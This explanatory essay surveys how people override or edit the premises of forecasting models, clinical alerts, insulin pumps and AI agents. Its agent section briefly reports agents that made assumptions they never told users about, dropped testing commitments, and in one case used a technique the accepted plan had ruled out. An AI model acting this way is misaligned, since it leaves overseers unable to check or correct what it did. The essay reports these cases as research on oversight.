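Data from everyday planning also suggest that people should decide only part of an adjustment. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at choosing whether to move a forecast up or down and at judging the size of downward changes, but poor at judging the size of upward ones. A method based on these findings was about as accurate as traditional ones, and it cut planning time by 38% in an online experiment.

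*Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) likewise found that downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones. It found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. If so, asking forecasters for their private information may often produce nothing useful, whether they apply it to the inputs or the output. Removing the bias from adjusted forecasts did improve them, so a company can recover some of the value of output adjustments after people have made them.

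Managers at another car-parts retailer overrode a model's stocking recommendations 48% of the time, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have, which implies that only about a fifth of the overrides were justified. They did better with new products and products with volatile demand.

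Some of the managers' errors came from pressure by independent shop owners, who wanted to stock less because they were careful with cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. When managers overrode recommendations for these shops, 37% of the changes were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned shops, and the stocking decisions got worse. Asking these managers for a forecast would not remove the pressure, because they could lower the forecast as easily as the order.

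Expert forecasts can be valuable inputs where past sales are missing or misleading. *Predictably Unpredictable?* used data from the manufacturer Canyon Bicycles, which had to forecast sales of products with no sales history. A machine-learning forecast had 24% less error than purely human forecasts, and adding the experts' predictions to the model cut the error by a further 14%, for a total reduction of about 35%.

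### Will people use an algorithm that they cannot adjust?

Older research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, suggests that banning output overrides altogether in response to these results could backfire. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people were paid for accuracy and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference held even when they could make only very small changes.

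The participants modified outputs, so the studies don't establish that letting people edit inputs would persuade them equally well. They do suggest that the hospital could compromise by letting the overseer change the nurse figure by one or two without explanation and requiring her to change a premise for anything larger.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from a system described as AI than to equally poor ones from a traditional model. They also made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. The experiments are better evidence of the AI label's effect, because at the retailer the system changed along with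 its description.

Planners can reasonably make smaller adjustments to a better system. But a planner can learn little from last week's error about whether she has private information this week, so if she reacts to it, she could easily make another adjustment without any special knowledge. Aloysius, one of the researchers, advises planners to step in only when they know of a special event that the system doesn't, such as a supplier's strike.

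### Decisions other than demand forecasts

Hospital admissions resemble retail sales in the ways that matter for these methods. Forecasts are frequent, outcomes are known within days, and outbreaks recur, so a hospital could ask the overseer to flag an outbreak and let the software estimate its size. A bank facing a novel risk has no earlier cases on which to base such an estimate, so a person has to estimate the size too. The bank can still ask for a private information adjustment, which needs no history of similar events, but without that history nobody can say how much weight the adjustment deserves.

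Before choosing either method, an organisation can check whether its experts have useful information that the system lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses human judgement to separate cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. The hospital could collect past weeks in which the system had nearly identical inputs and forecast 200 admissions. If admissions were higher in the weeks when the overseer had predicted more, she was using information that the system lacked. If her predictions were unrelated to the results, the hospital would have little reason to let her adjust either the inputs or the forecast.

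The check works only if the organisation eventually learns the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it, so it can score its analysts only on the loans it made. If the overseer asks for 44 nurses because she thinks the hospital accepts too high a risk of cancelled operations, later admissions figures won't show whether she was right.

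## What happens when clinicians correct the data or overrule the advice?

A retailer finds out within months whether a merchant's change to a forecast improved it. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a drug may never find out whether she was right, because most patients would have come to no harm either way. Researchers who study clinical software therefore rely heavily on counting overrides, reading doctors' reasons for them and asking other clinicians to judge them.

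### Dismissing an alert

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software compares the prescription with the patient's record and may display an alert, such as one about an interaction with another drug. A doctor who dismisses the alert and prescribes anyway overrides the software's conclusion. The record stays the same, so the alert can reappear with the next prescription.

Override rates vary widely. Doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, covers 46,212 medication alerts and reports override rates of 22% in the emergency room, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients.

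Reviewers disagree with doctors about some of these overrides. A systematic review by Poly and colleagues, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), found average override rates between 46% and 96%, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors can make many mistakes even when reviewers approve of most overrides. If doctors override 90 of every 100 alerts and reviewers approve of 80% of the overrides, the doctors have wrongly dismissed 18 alerts, which is more than the 10 they accepted. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones. But a high override rate may equally mean that the alerts are bad. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance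 Capacity* advises managers to monitor the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards, instead of relying on the rate.

The reasons that doctors pick from a menu are only partly useful. At the Medina hospital, the most common reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and another 27% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. The software counted these responses as overrides, even though the doctors said they would follow the advice. The menu choice doesn't show whether they then did the monitoring.

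*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 88% of those cases they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. A doctor who wants a second measurement doubts a premise. If the new reading is normal and she enters it, she corrects the data that set off the alert, but until then the record shows her doubt as a rejected conclusion. Users typed only 98 comments, which gave more specific reasons, such as that a patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

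Patterns across many overrides can suggest reasons that nobody wrote down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of earlier use, compared with about 4% for other patients, based on the study's counts. The clinicians probably reasoned that someone who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. Earlier tolerance is relevant evidence, although a longer course might still harm a patient who tolerated a short one.

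Some alerts use the wrong data. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that used diagnoses such as depression from a patient's problem list instead of the admission diagnosis. Nurses can dismiss this alert for one patient after another without changing the faulty rule. Similarly, central-bank staff can correct a wage forecast every quarter without fixing the wage equation.

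Machine learning can reduce the number of pointless alerts. MedGuard, which checks whether prescriptions fit patients' diagnoses, raised alerts for only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of those alerts, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*. Doctors who accepted an alert either changed the prescription or added a missing diagnosis to the record. Adding the diagnosis corrects a premise, so other software that reads the record can use the correction too.

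Other AI systems have done worse. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk cases overall but only 53% when limited to data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. It had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions, and a doctor loses little by ignoring a warning about something she already suspects. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of another sepsis warning, in which 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other providers said an alert had changed how they managed the patient.

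### The broken leg

A clinician has the best reason to override a conclusion when she knows a decisive fact that the software has no input for. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and academic field. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, and any sensible person drops the prediction.

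The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the statistics behind it. Changing the professor's age or field would not represent the broken leg, so recomputing can't help, and the overseer has to replace the conclusion. A bank whose model responds only to GDP is in the same position when a trade war threatens exporters. Hospital software might likewise recommend that a patient about to spend three months at sea take a drug that requires weekly blood tests.

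A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Meehl thought people should override a formula when they have a fact that clear, and otherwise hardly ever. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients. A doctor finds facts as clear as a broken leg in 4 of the 20 wrong cases and corrects those diagnoses, which raises the score to 84. If she also reverses the formula for 6 other patients because of a vague feeling, she will on average spoil 5 right answers and fix 1 wrong one, and the score drops back to 80. With 18 such reversals, it drops to 72, well below the formula's original 80.

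Clinicians do seem to find "broken legs", or reasons to make an exception to a formula, too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) discussed studies in which clinicians could see a formula's result and decide whether to use it. They generally did worse than if they had always followed the formula, because they identified too many exceptions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians with formulas in 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the rest showed little difference. This is weaker evidence about overrides, because it mostly concerns how well people predict by themselves. Both reviews predate modern AI, but the merchants who did well with new products and badly with established ones made a similar mistake.

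A hospital could test its clinicians by recording the exception they claim with each override and later counting how often the formula would have been wrong. If one kind of exception recurs and the clinicians are usually right about it, the developers can add an input for it, so clinicians can then enter the fact as a premise.

### Correcting a finding on an X-ray

Concept bottleneck models let a clinician correct what the software found in an image, then recompute the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 3. The first part of each model estimates ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second part computes the grade from those ten values alone.

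Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing the model's estimates with values that radiologists had already recorded for the same X-rays. The task also suited the method, because radiologists use findings of this kind to assign the grade.

One version of the model became slightly less accurate after corrections. Koh and colleagues had trained its two parts together and weighted accuracy on the grade much more heavily than accuracy on the findings, so the model's values no longer matched the findings they were supposed to represent. This can happen when the values contain extra information, which researchers call leakage.

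Suppose the first part of a model learns to score bone spurs at 0.9 when the joint also looks badly worn and at 0.7 when it doesn't. The second part learns to grade 0.9 as "severe" and 0.7 as "mild". A radiologist examines a knee with a score of 0.7, agrees that there is a bone spur and sets the value to 1. The grade changes from "mild" to "severe", although she only confirmed a bone spur that the model had already detected.

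Leakage also weakens traceability, because the listed findings no longer fully explain the grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as making models harder to interpret and correct. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model that responds badly to corrections always has leakage, but responding well does not rule it out.

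*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that leakage is more likely when the listed findings leave out something that matters for the answer. Researchers disagree about how to handle this. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the extra information the values can carry, and in its tests accuracy rose steadily with each simulated correction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the list of findings is incomplete. Models that allow it can remain accurate and respond well to corrections, provided a correction doesn't erase the leaked information and the model keeps the information about each finding separate. A radiologist who uses such a model may get better grades, but part of each grade will depend on information she can't see or edit.

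All these tests assume that somebody makes the right corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied what people do in practice. Their 705 participants, recruited from the public, had to either sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent or tell two species of sparrow apart. The AI was right about 80% of the items. The table gives the participants' accuracy with different kinds of help.

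| Help from the AI | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and findings | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and findings, which participants could correct | 83% | 83% |

Letting participants correct the findings added almost nothing beyond letting them see the findings. About a third of the participants who could make corrections never did. Overall, participants changed only 22% of the wrong findings in the emails and 33% of those in the sparrow pictures.

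Corrections did seem to help with the sparrows, whose features are easier to check than whether an email creates time pressure. Participants in that study who made at least one correction were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the AI's answer. They may have been more motivated, but excluding people who made no corrections did not improve the results for emails. Experienced radiologists would probably recognise wrong findings more reliably than these participants did. However, Bogani and colleagues point out that people who are confident in their own classification have less reason to consult the findings.

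### Entering food that nobody ate

The radiologist corrects a finding because she believes it is wrong, whereas some people with diabetes knowingly enter false data to get the dose they want.

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures the user's glucose, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump every few minutes. The user enters the grams of carbohydrate in each meal so the pump can deliver a larger dose before the food raises her glucose. To get more insulin, users sometimes enter carbohydrates that they don't eat, which they call "fake carbs."

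A simplified formula for the dose is

dose = carbohydrates ÷ grams covered by one unit + (glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit − insulin still active

In a hypothetical example, a pregnant woman's glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre and her target is 100. According to her settings, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers her glucose by 50. One unit from an earlier dose is still active, so the system recommends 100 ÷ 50 − 1 = 1 unit. But pregnancy has made her resistant to insulin, and a unit now lowers her glucose by only 33. She rightly thinks she needs 2 units, and she can get them in three ways.

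| What she does | Dose | Glucose the software predicts | Glucose that results | What a reader of the record would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation | 1 unit | 100 | 133 | Nothing unusual |
| Changes the fall per unit to 33 | 2 units | 100 | 100 | She has become resistant to insulin |
| Orders 2 units by hand | 2 units | 50 | 100 | She wanted more than the system recommended |
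| Enters 10 grams that she doesn't eat | 2 units | 100 | 100 | She had a snack |

Changing the setting is a premise override, and ordering the dose by hand is a conclusion override. The false snack is also a conclusion override, even though it has the form of a premise override, because she started from the 2 units she wanted and chose the number of grams that would produce them. The 10 grams are an implied premise of the kind that central banks compute, except that she knows it is false.

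The false entry continues to affect her treatment after this dose. When she orders 2 units by hand, the software predicts that her glucose will fall to 50, which is dangerously low. It may then cut her background insulin, which would undo part of her override. When she enters a false snack instead, the software adds an expected rise of 50 to its forecast, which no longer calls for a cut. A woman interviewed for *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* used false entries this way after changing her settings did not work. She explained that after a false entry, her system assumes she still has carbohydrates to absorb and so "reacts a little more aggressively".

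If she is wrong about her resistance, and one unit still lowers her glucose by 50, both the manual dose and the false snack will bring her glucose down to 50. The software predicts the fall after the manual dose and can reduce her insulin early. After the false snack, its forecast includes a rise that won't happen, so it will probably respond later.

The false entry also hides the fault in her settings. The software predicted 100 and the sensor measured 100, so the record contains no sign that the fall per unit is wrong. Her doctor might conclude from the false entry that she should snack less. With the manual dose, the record would have shown a prediction of 50 and a result of 100, which is evidence of insulin resistance that her doctor could use to correct the setting.

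Evidence from users is consistent with some of these effects but does not isolate them. *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* compared pump entries with food diaries after users had switched to automatic mode. At six months, they entered an average of 230 grams of carbohydrate a day into the pump but recorded 184 grams in their diaries. Users may have entered false amounts into the pump or forgotten to write down snacks, and either would produce this gap.

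The effect on later doses depends on the system. A randomised trial, *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, tested overstated entries for a 45-gram meal on a system that can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The median meal dose was 8.4 units with the overstated entry and 4.8 with the correct one. Background insulin was 4.3 units with the overstated entry and 5.7 with the correct one, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference was real, the system offset about 1.4 of the 3.6 extra units.

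Many users make false entries because they cannot edit the premise they disagree with. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* (Resi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), a position statement from Italian diabetes societies, gives the recommended fasting glucose during pregnancy as 70 to 95, but the lowest target that the SmartGuard system accepts is 100. SmartGuard also reduces a meal dose when it predicts low glucose, and users can't switch this off. The statement therefore suggests that pregnant users add 10% to 70% to the carbohydrates in a meal, which means entering 55 to 85 grams for a 50-gram meal. Another system, Control-IQ, has a target of 112.5 to 120 even in its strictest mode, and two pregnant women described in *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* still needed manual doses or false entries to correct high glucose.

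A system that lets users openly request more insulin reduces the need for false entries. CamAPS FX has a Boost function that increases insulin delivery by about 35% for up to an hour, and Resi and colleagues advise its users to take a manual dose after a meal instead of relying on fake carbs. They base most of this device-specific advice on clinical experience, since few trials have tested it. Medtronic MiniMed, which makes SmartGuard, tells users not to make false entries at all. Its *Bolusing in SmartGuard™ technology* (2026) warns that they can cause low glucose and affect how the system delivers insulin. A pregnant user could therefore hear opposite advice from her doctor and her pump's manufacturer.

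Ordering the dose openly is better for the record, but it isn't always safe. By the time a user notices that her glucose is high, the program has usually already increased her insulin, and the extra insulin takes time to work. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that adding a manual dose is then likely to make her glucose too low, and recommends first checking how much insulin the system has delivered.

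The woman in the example misleads only her own software and perhaps her doctor, whereas a doctor who exaggerates a patient's illness to gain priority on a transplant waiting list takes an organ from someone else. The woman's motive is also easy to defend because she needs the insulin, but a program that recomputes from a false premise can't detect whether the motive behind it was good.

### What US guidance expects clinicians to be able to review

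US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions without dictating them. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

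To meet the last criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs. A plain-language description should cover how the algorithm works, which data its developers used and how it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant gaps, such as missing or unexpected input values. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

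One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the clinician can't see clearly which information the program took from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the recommendation. She also lacks details about the training and validation data. The program may still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

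Software for urgent decisions fails too, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of its earlier language that also counted urgency against software on the third criterion. An insulin calculator for patients is a device both because its decisions are urgent and because its user is not a health professional. The knee model analyses X-rays, so it would be a device no matter how clearly it listed its findings.

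The guidance is separate from any legal duty of human oversight. Under it, clinicians should be able to review the premises, but the software need not let them edit those premises. In several of the guidance's examples, the clinician reviews, revises and finalises the software's output. A program could therefore qualify if it showed a doctor that it had used an outdated blood test but gave her no way to enter the new result and recompute. She could reject the recommendation, but she would have to work out what the software would have advised with the new result.

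## Where can an overseer edit an AI agent's premises?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. People who use an agent can edit many of its premises, but these are in different places, and the one that matters may not be written down anywhere.

Suppose the hospital asks an agent to staff next week. The agent looks up the admissions forecast, works out how many nurses the hospital needs, drafts a rota and emails an agency to book any extra nurses. It can draw on seven kinds of premise.

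| Premise | Example | Who can usually edit it | What the edit changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Allow 5 patients per nurse" | The developer, the hospital or the user | Steps taken after the agent reads the new version | Steps already taken |
| Retrieved documents | The admissions forecast | Whoever maintains the document | Steps that read it again | Figures based on the old version |
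| Stored memory | Last winter's staffing plan | The user, if the software displays it | Later tasks that use it | A task that has already loaded it |
| Written plan | "Step 4: email the agency" | The user | Steps not yet taken | Completed steps |
| Visible reasoning | "The outbreak mainly affects children" | The user, in a few interfaces | The answer, and sometimes later reasoning | Earlier rounds of the conversation |
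| Policy document | "A manager approves all agency bookings" | The hospital | Every later decision under the policy | Decisions already made |
| Facts in the model's weights | How long norovirus lasts | The model's developer | Later answers that use the fact | Answers already given |

An overseer can't edit a model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training, but she can state the correct fact in the instructions and hope that the model uses it.

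An overseer might not control the agent's instructions. Among the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another saw only the results of agents that a different team had set up.

Agents also fill gaps in their instructions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent never reported to its user, including assumptions it made because the requirements were incomplete. If the staffing agent assumes that agency nurses can work nights and never mentions it, the overseer won't know to edit that premise until something goes wrong on a night shift.

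### Editing the plan

Designers have done more to make the plan editable than any other premise. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that writes its plan as a list of steps in plain English. The user can rewrite a step, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. In one example, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site sells it officially, so she changes that step. The software can also save a plan after a task, and the user can edit it before reusing it.

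*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people edit the results of steps as well. The system helps scientists search the literature from inside a document. If the agent finds twelve papers, the user can delete two, add one it missed and let the next step work from the corrected list. This edit overrides the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next. If the user rewrites a step so that the rest of the plan no longer makes sense, the system replaces the later steps. Steps must run in order because a later step may need an earlier result.

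In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat interface with the same underlying agent. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their Cocoa plans. They rated Cocoa significantly easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, but their ratings of how useful the results were did not differ. Some participants wanted to keep the steps that Cocoa had replaced so they could refer to the old results.

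A list of steps shows what an agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) therefore lists the assumptions behind a coding agent's plan separately from its steps. Each assumption has a label showing what supports it: evidence in the existing code, a named outside source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing. The agent also rereads its finished draft for assumptions it used but did not state. The developer can reject any assumption and send the plan back for revision.

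Any assumption the overseer doesn't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because repeated requests for confirmation can make people approve without reading. One developer they interviewed described pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The drawback is that the record doesn't show whether the overseer checked an accepted assumption or never read it.

Sixteen developers tested Waypoint. Each planned one new feature with it and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

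| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests to correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Developers' commitments that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

Much of the difference in the last row could come from Waypoint's instructions to check work against the plan and keep evidence, rather than from the plan being editable. Six of the seven commitments that agents dropped in ordinary plan mode concerned testing, final checks or working in small increments. Even with Waypoint, one agent used a technique that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out.

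The developers were also more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, although they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. An overseer could likewise become more confident without understanding more.

### When does editing a plan help?

*Magentic-UI* reports a large benefit from human input, measured with a simulated user. This user was a second language model that had seen a human-written plan for each question. On 162 questions that require web searches, files or calculations, the agent succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% with the simulated user. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when the agent had none, so the gain combines better plans, help during the task and answers the agent didn't produce.

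*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) separates these effects better. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for three of the tasks.

| Task | What was wrong | Neither | Edit plan | Step in | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
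| Two currency trades | The plan put both trades in one step, so the agent made only one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | Nothing in the plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip | The plan was correct, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing the plan helped when the plan was faulty, and stepping in helped when the agent carried out a good plan badly. Letting people edit a plan that was already correct made the outcome worse. Merchants similarly gained little from adjusting forecasts for established products. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results.

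People who stepped in could replace the agent's next action, which they did 445 times, or give feedback and let it try again, which they did 254 times. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. People overseeing an agent today would probably see more plans that are already right, so needless edits could be a bigger problem.

Overseers also need to edit plans after work has begun. In a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, several changed their plans while the agent was running, with mixed success, and three were disappointed that the agent had not applied their changes. One participant's agent priced aquarium tickets on the assumption that the participant did not live in Washington State. Four participants wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

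### Approving, editing or rejecting one action

An overseer can also wait until the agent proposes a particular action. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a popular toolkit for building agents, describes software that pauses an agent before it uses certain tools. A person then has up to four options: approve the action, edit its details, reject it with an optional explanation, or respond in place of the tool.

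Suppose the staffing agent proposes an email asking for 4 nurses, and the overseer changes the number to 6. This overrides the agent's conclusion, but the agent continues working, and its record still contains the request for 4. It might notice the mismatch and send another email. LangChain therefore adds a note telling the model that a reviewer deliberately replaced the action and that it shouldn't repeat the original. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, since a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and use the tool several times.

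Responding in place of the tool is meant for questions the agent asks, such as "Is the outbreak confirmed?" The answer becomes a premise for the next step. LangChain warns against using this option to refuse an action, because the model treats the response as the result of a successful action. If the overseer blocked the email by responding "not this week", the agent might conclude that the agency had received the request and had no nurses available.

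### Correcting a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some interfaces let people edit that reasoning. The idea is older than today's reasoning models. *AI Chains* (2021) split a task among several model calls and let users correct the text passed between them.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a system that displays a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. A user can add, delete or rewrite any part, and the model then writes a new answer from the edited text. Hippo also pauses for the user's input on assumptions that depend on her, such as her holiday budget.

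Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plainer interface in which they could also edit the reasoning. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo versus 4.19 with the plainer interface, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 versus 4.69. Their satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly. Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo asked them a question, and only four added their own experiences or opinions with the plainer interface. One said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Asking a specific question is probably a better way to get a missing premise than providing an edit button.

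Systems differ in how much they recompute after an edit. In *Co-CoT* (2025), when a user asks the model to revise a step of its reasoning, such as step 2, the model regenerates the affected steps. If a system regenerated only the answer, step 3 could still rest on the assumption the user had just corrected.

*Deep Interaction* (2026) lets the user edit only the latest round of reasoning and locks earlier rounds, so that a change to an old one can't contradict what came after it. The new answer depends only on the user's question and the edited reasoning, on the assumption that the reasoning already includes everything relevant from the earlier conversation. If an overseer had mentioned a ward closure three messages ago and the reasoning left it out, editing another premise would accidentally drop the closure from the new answer.

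### Changing a written policy

The edits described so far mostly affect one task. An organisation can change many decisions at once by editing a written policy that its software reads before each decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that classify messages this way. A developer supplies the policy along with the message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks it. An ordinary classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, so changing a rule usually requires retraining. With a written policy, teams can apply a change in hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

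The hospital could use such a model to decide which of the agent's emails need a manager's approval. Suppose the policy requires approval for bookings above £1,000, and the agent proposes one for £800. The overseer can send that email to a manager anyway, which overrides one conclusion. If she lowers the limit to £500, every later booking between £500 and £1,000 will go to a manager too. Because that change lasts, it is also a reconfiguration. She can preview its effects by running last month's emails through the new policy, but the change can't undo emails already sent without approval.

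A clear policy doesn't guarantee correct decisions. On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 46.3% of the time, and GPT-5, then a leading general model, was right 43.2% of the time. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better, and that reasoning from a policy can take a lot of time and computing power. An organisation may therefore give up some accuracy to have rules that its staff can read and change.

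### Contesting one argument

In the designs above, a language model recomputes the result after an edit, and its answer may change for reasons unrelated to that edit. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the model only to produce arguments for and against a claim and to score their strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then calculates the verdict. Anyone who disagrees can change a score, or add or remove an argument, and run the formula again.

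The claim itself has a starting score. When support is stronger than attack,

final score = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)

and when attack is stronger,

final score = start − start × (attack − support)

The system accepts a claim that scores above 0.5. Two arguments on the same side, with strengths v and w, have a combined strength of 1 − (1 − v)(1 − w).

Suppose a model is assessing the claim that a hospital will need extra nurses next week, starting from a neutral score of 0.5. The model gives one argument in favour, that a nearby school has reported an outbreak (0.6), and one against, that the last outbreak did not raise admissions (0.9). The overseer remembers that building work had the hospital sending patients elsewhere during the last outbreak.

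| What she changes | Support | Attack | Final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 | No extra nurses |
| Adds another argument in favour (0.5) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | No extra nurses |
| Lowers the argument against to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Extra nurses |
| Adds the building work as an argument against the argument against (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.575 | Extra nurses |

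The last two edits give the same verdict, but only the last one records her reason.

Freedman and colleagues give a real case in which lowering a fallacious argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a verdict from false to true. They also prove that, with this formula, strengthening an argument in favour can never lower the final score, and strengthening one against can never raise it. This doesn't guarantee that the overseer judges the arguments correctly, and they had not yet tested the method with people.

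The approach reduces accuracy. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly, 74% to 76% with arguments and a neutral starting score, and 80% to 83% with arguments and a starting score it supplied itself. That score is the model's own confidence in the claim, and no listed argument explains it. The more accurate of the two argument-based versions therefore relies partly on a premise that an overseer can change but can't examine. *MArgE* (2025) extends this work by combining arguments from several language models.

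### After the agent has acted

A verdict or plan is easy to revise before anyone has acted on it. Suppose the agent has decided to book 4 agency nurses for a suspected outbreak, and laboratory tests then rule the outbreak out. If the agent hasn't booked the nurses yet, it can drop the plan.

| What the overseer does | Before the agent emails the agency | After the email |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the forecast and recomputes | The plan returns to 40 nurses, and no email goes out | The plan returns to 40 nurses, but the agency still sends 4 |
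| Edits the email | The agency receives the corrected request | She has to send a second email |
| Rejects the email | The agency hears nothing | Nothing changes |
| Changes the approval policy | A manager checks this booking | A manager checks only later bookings |
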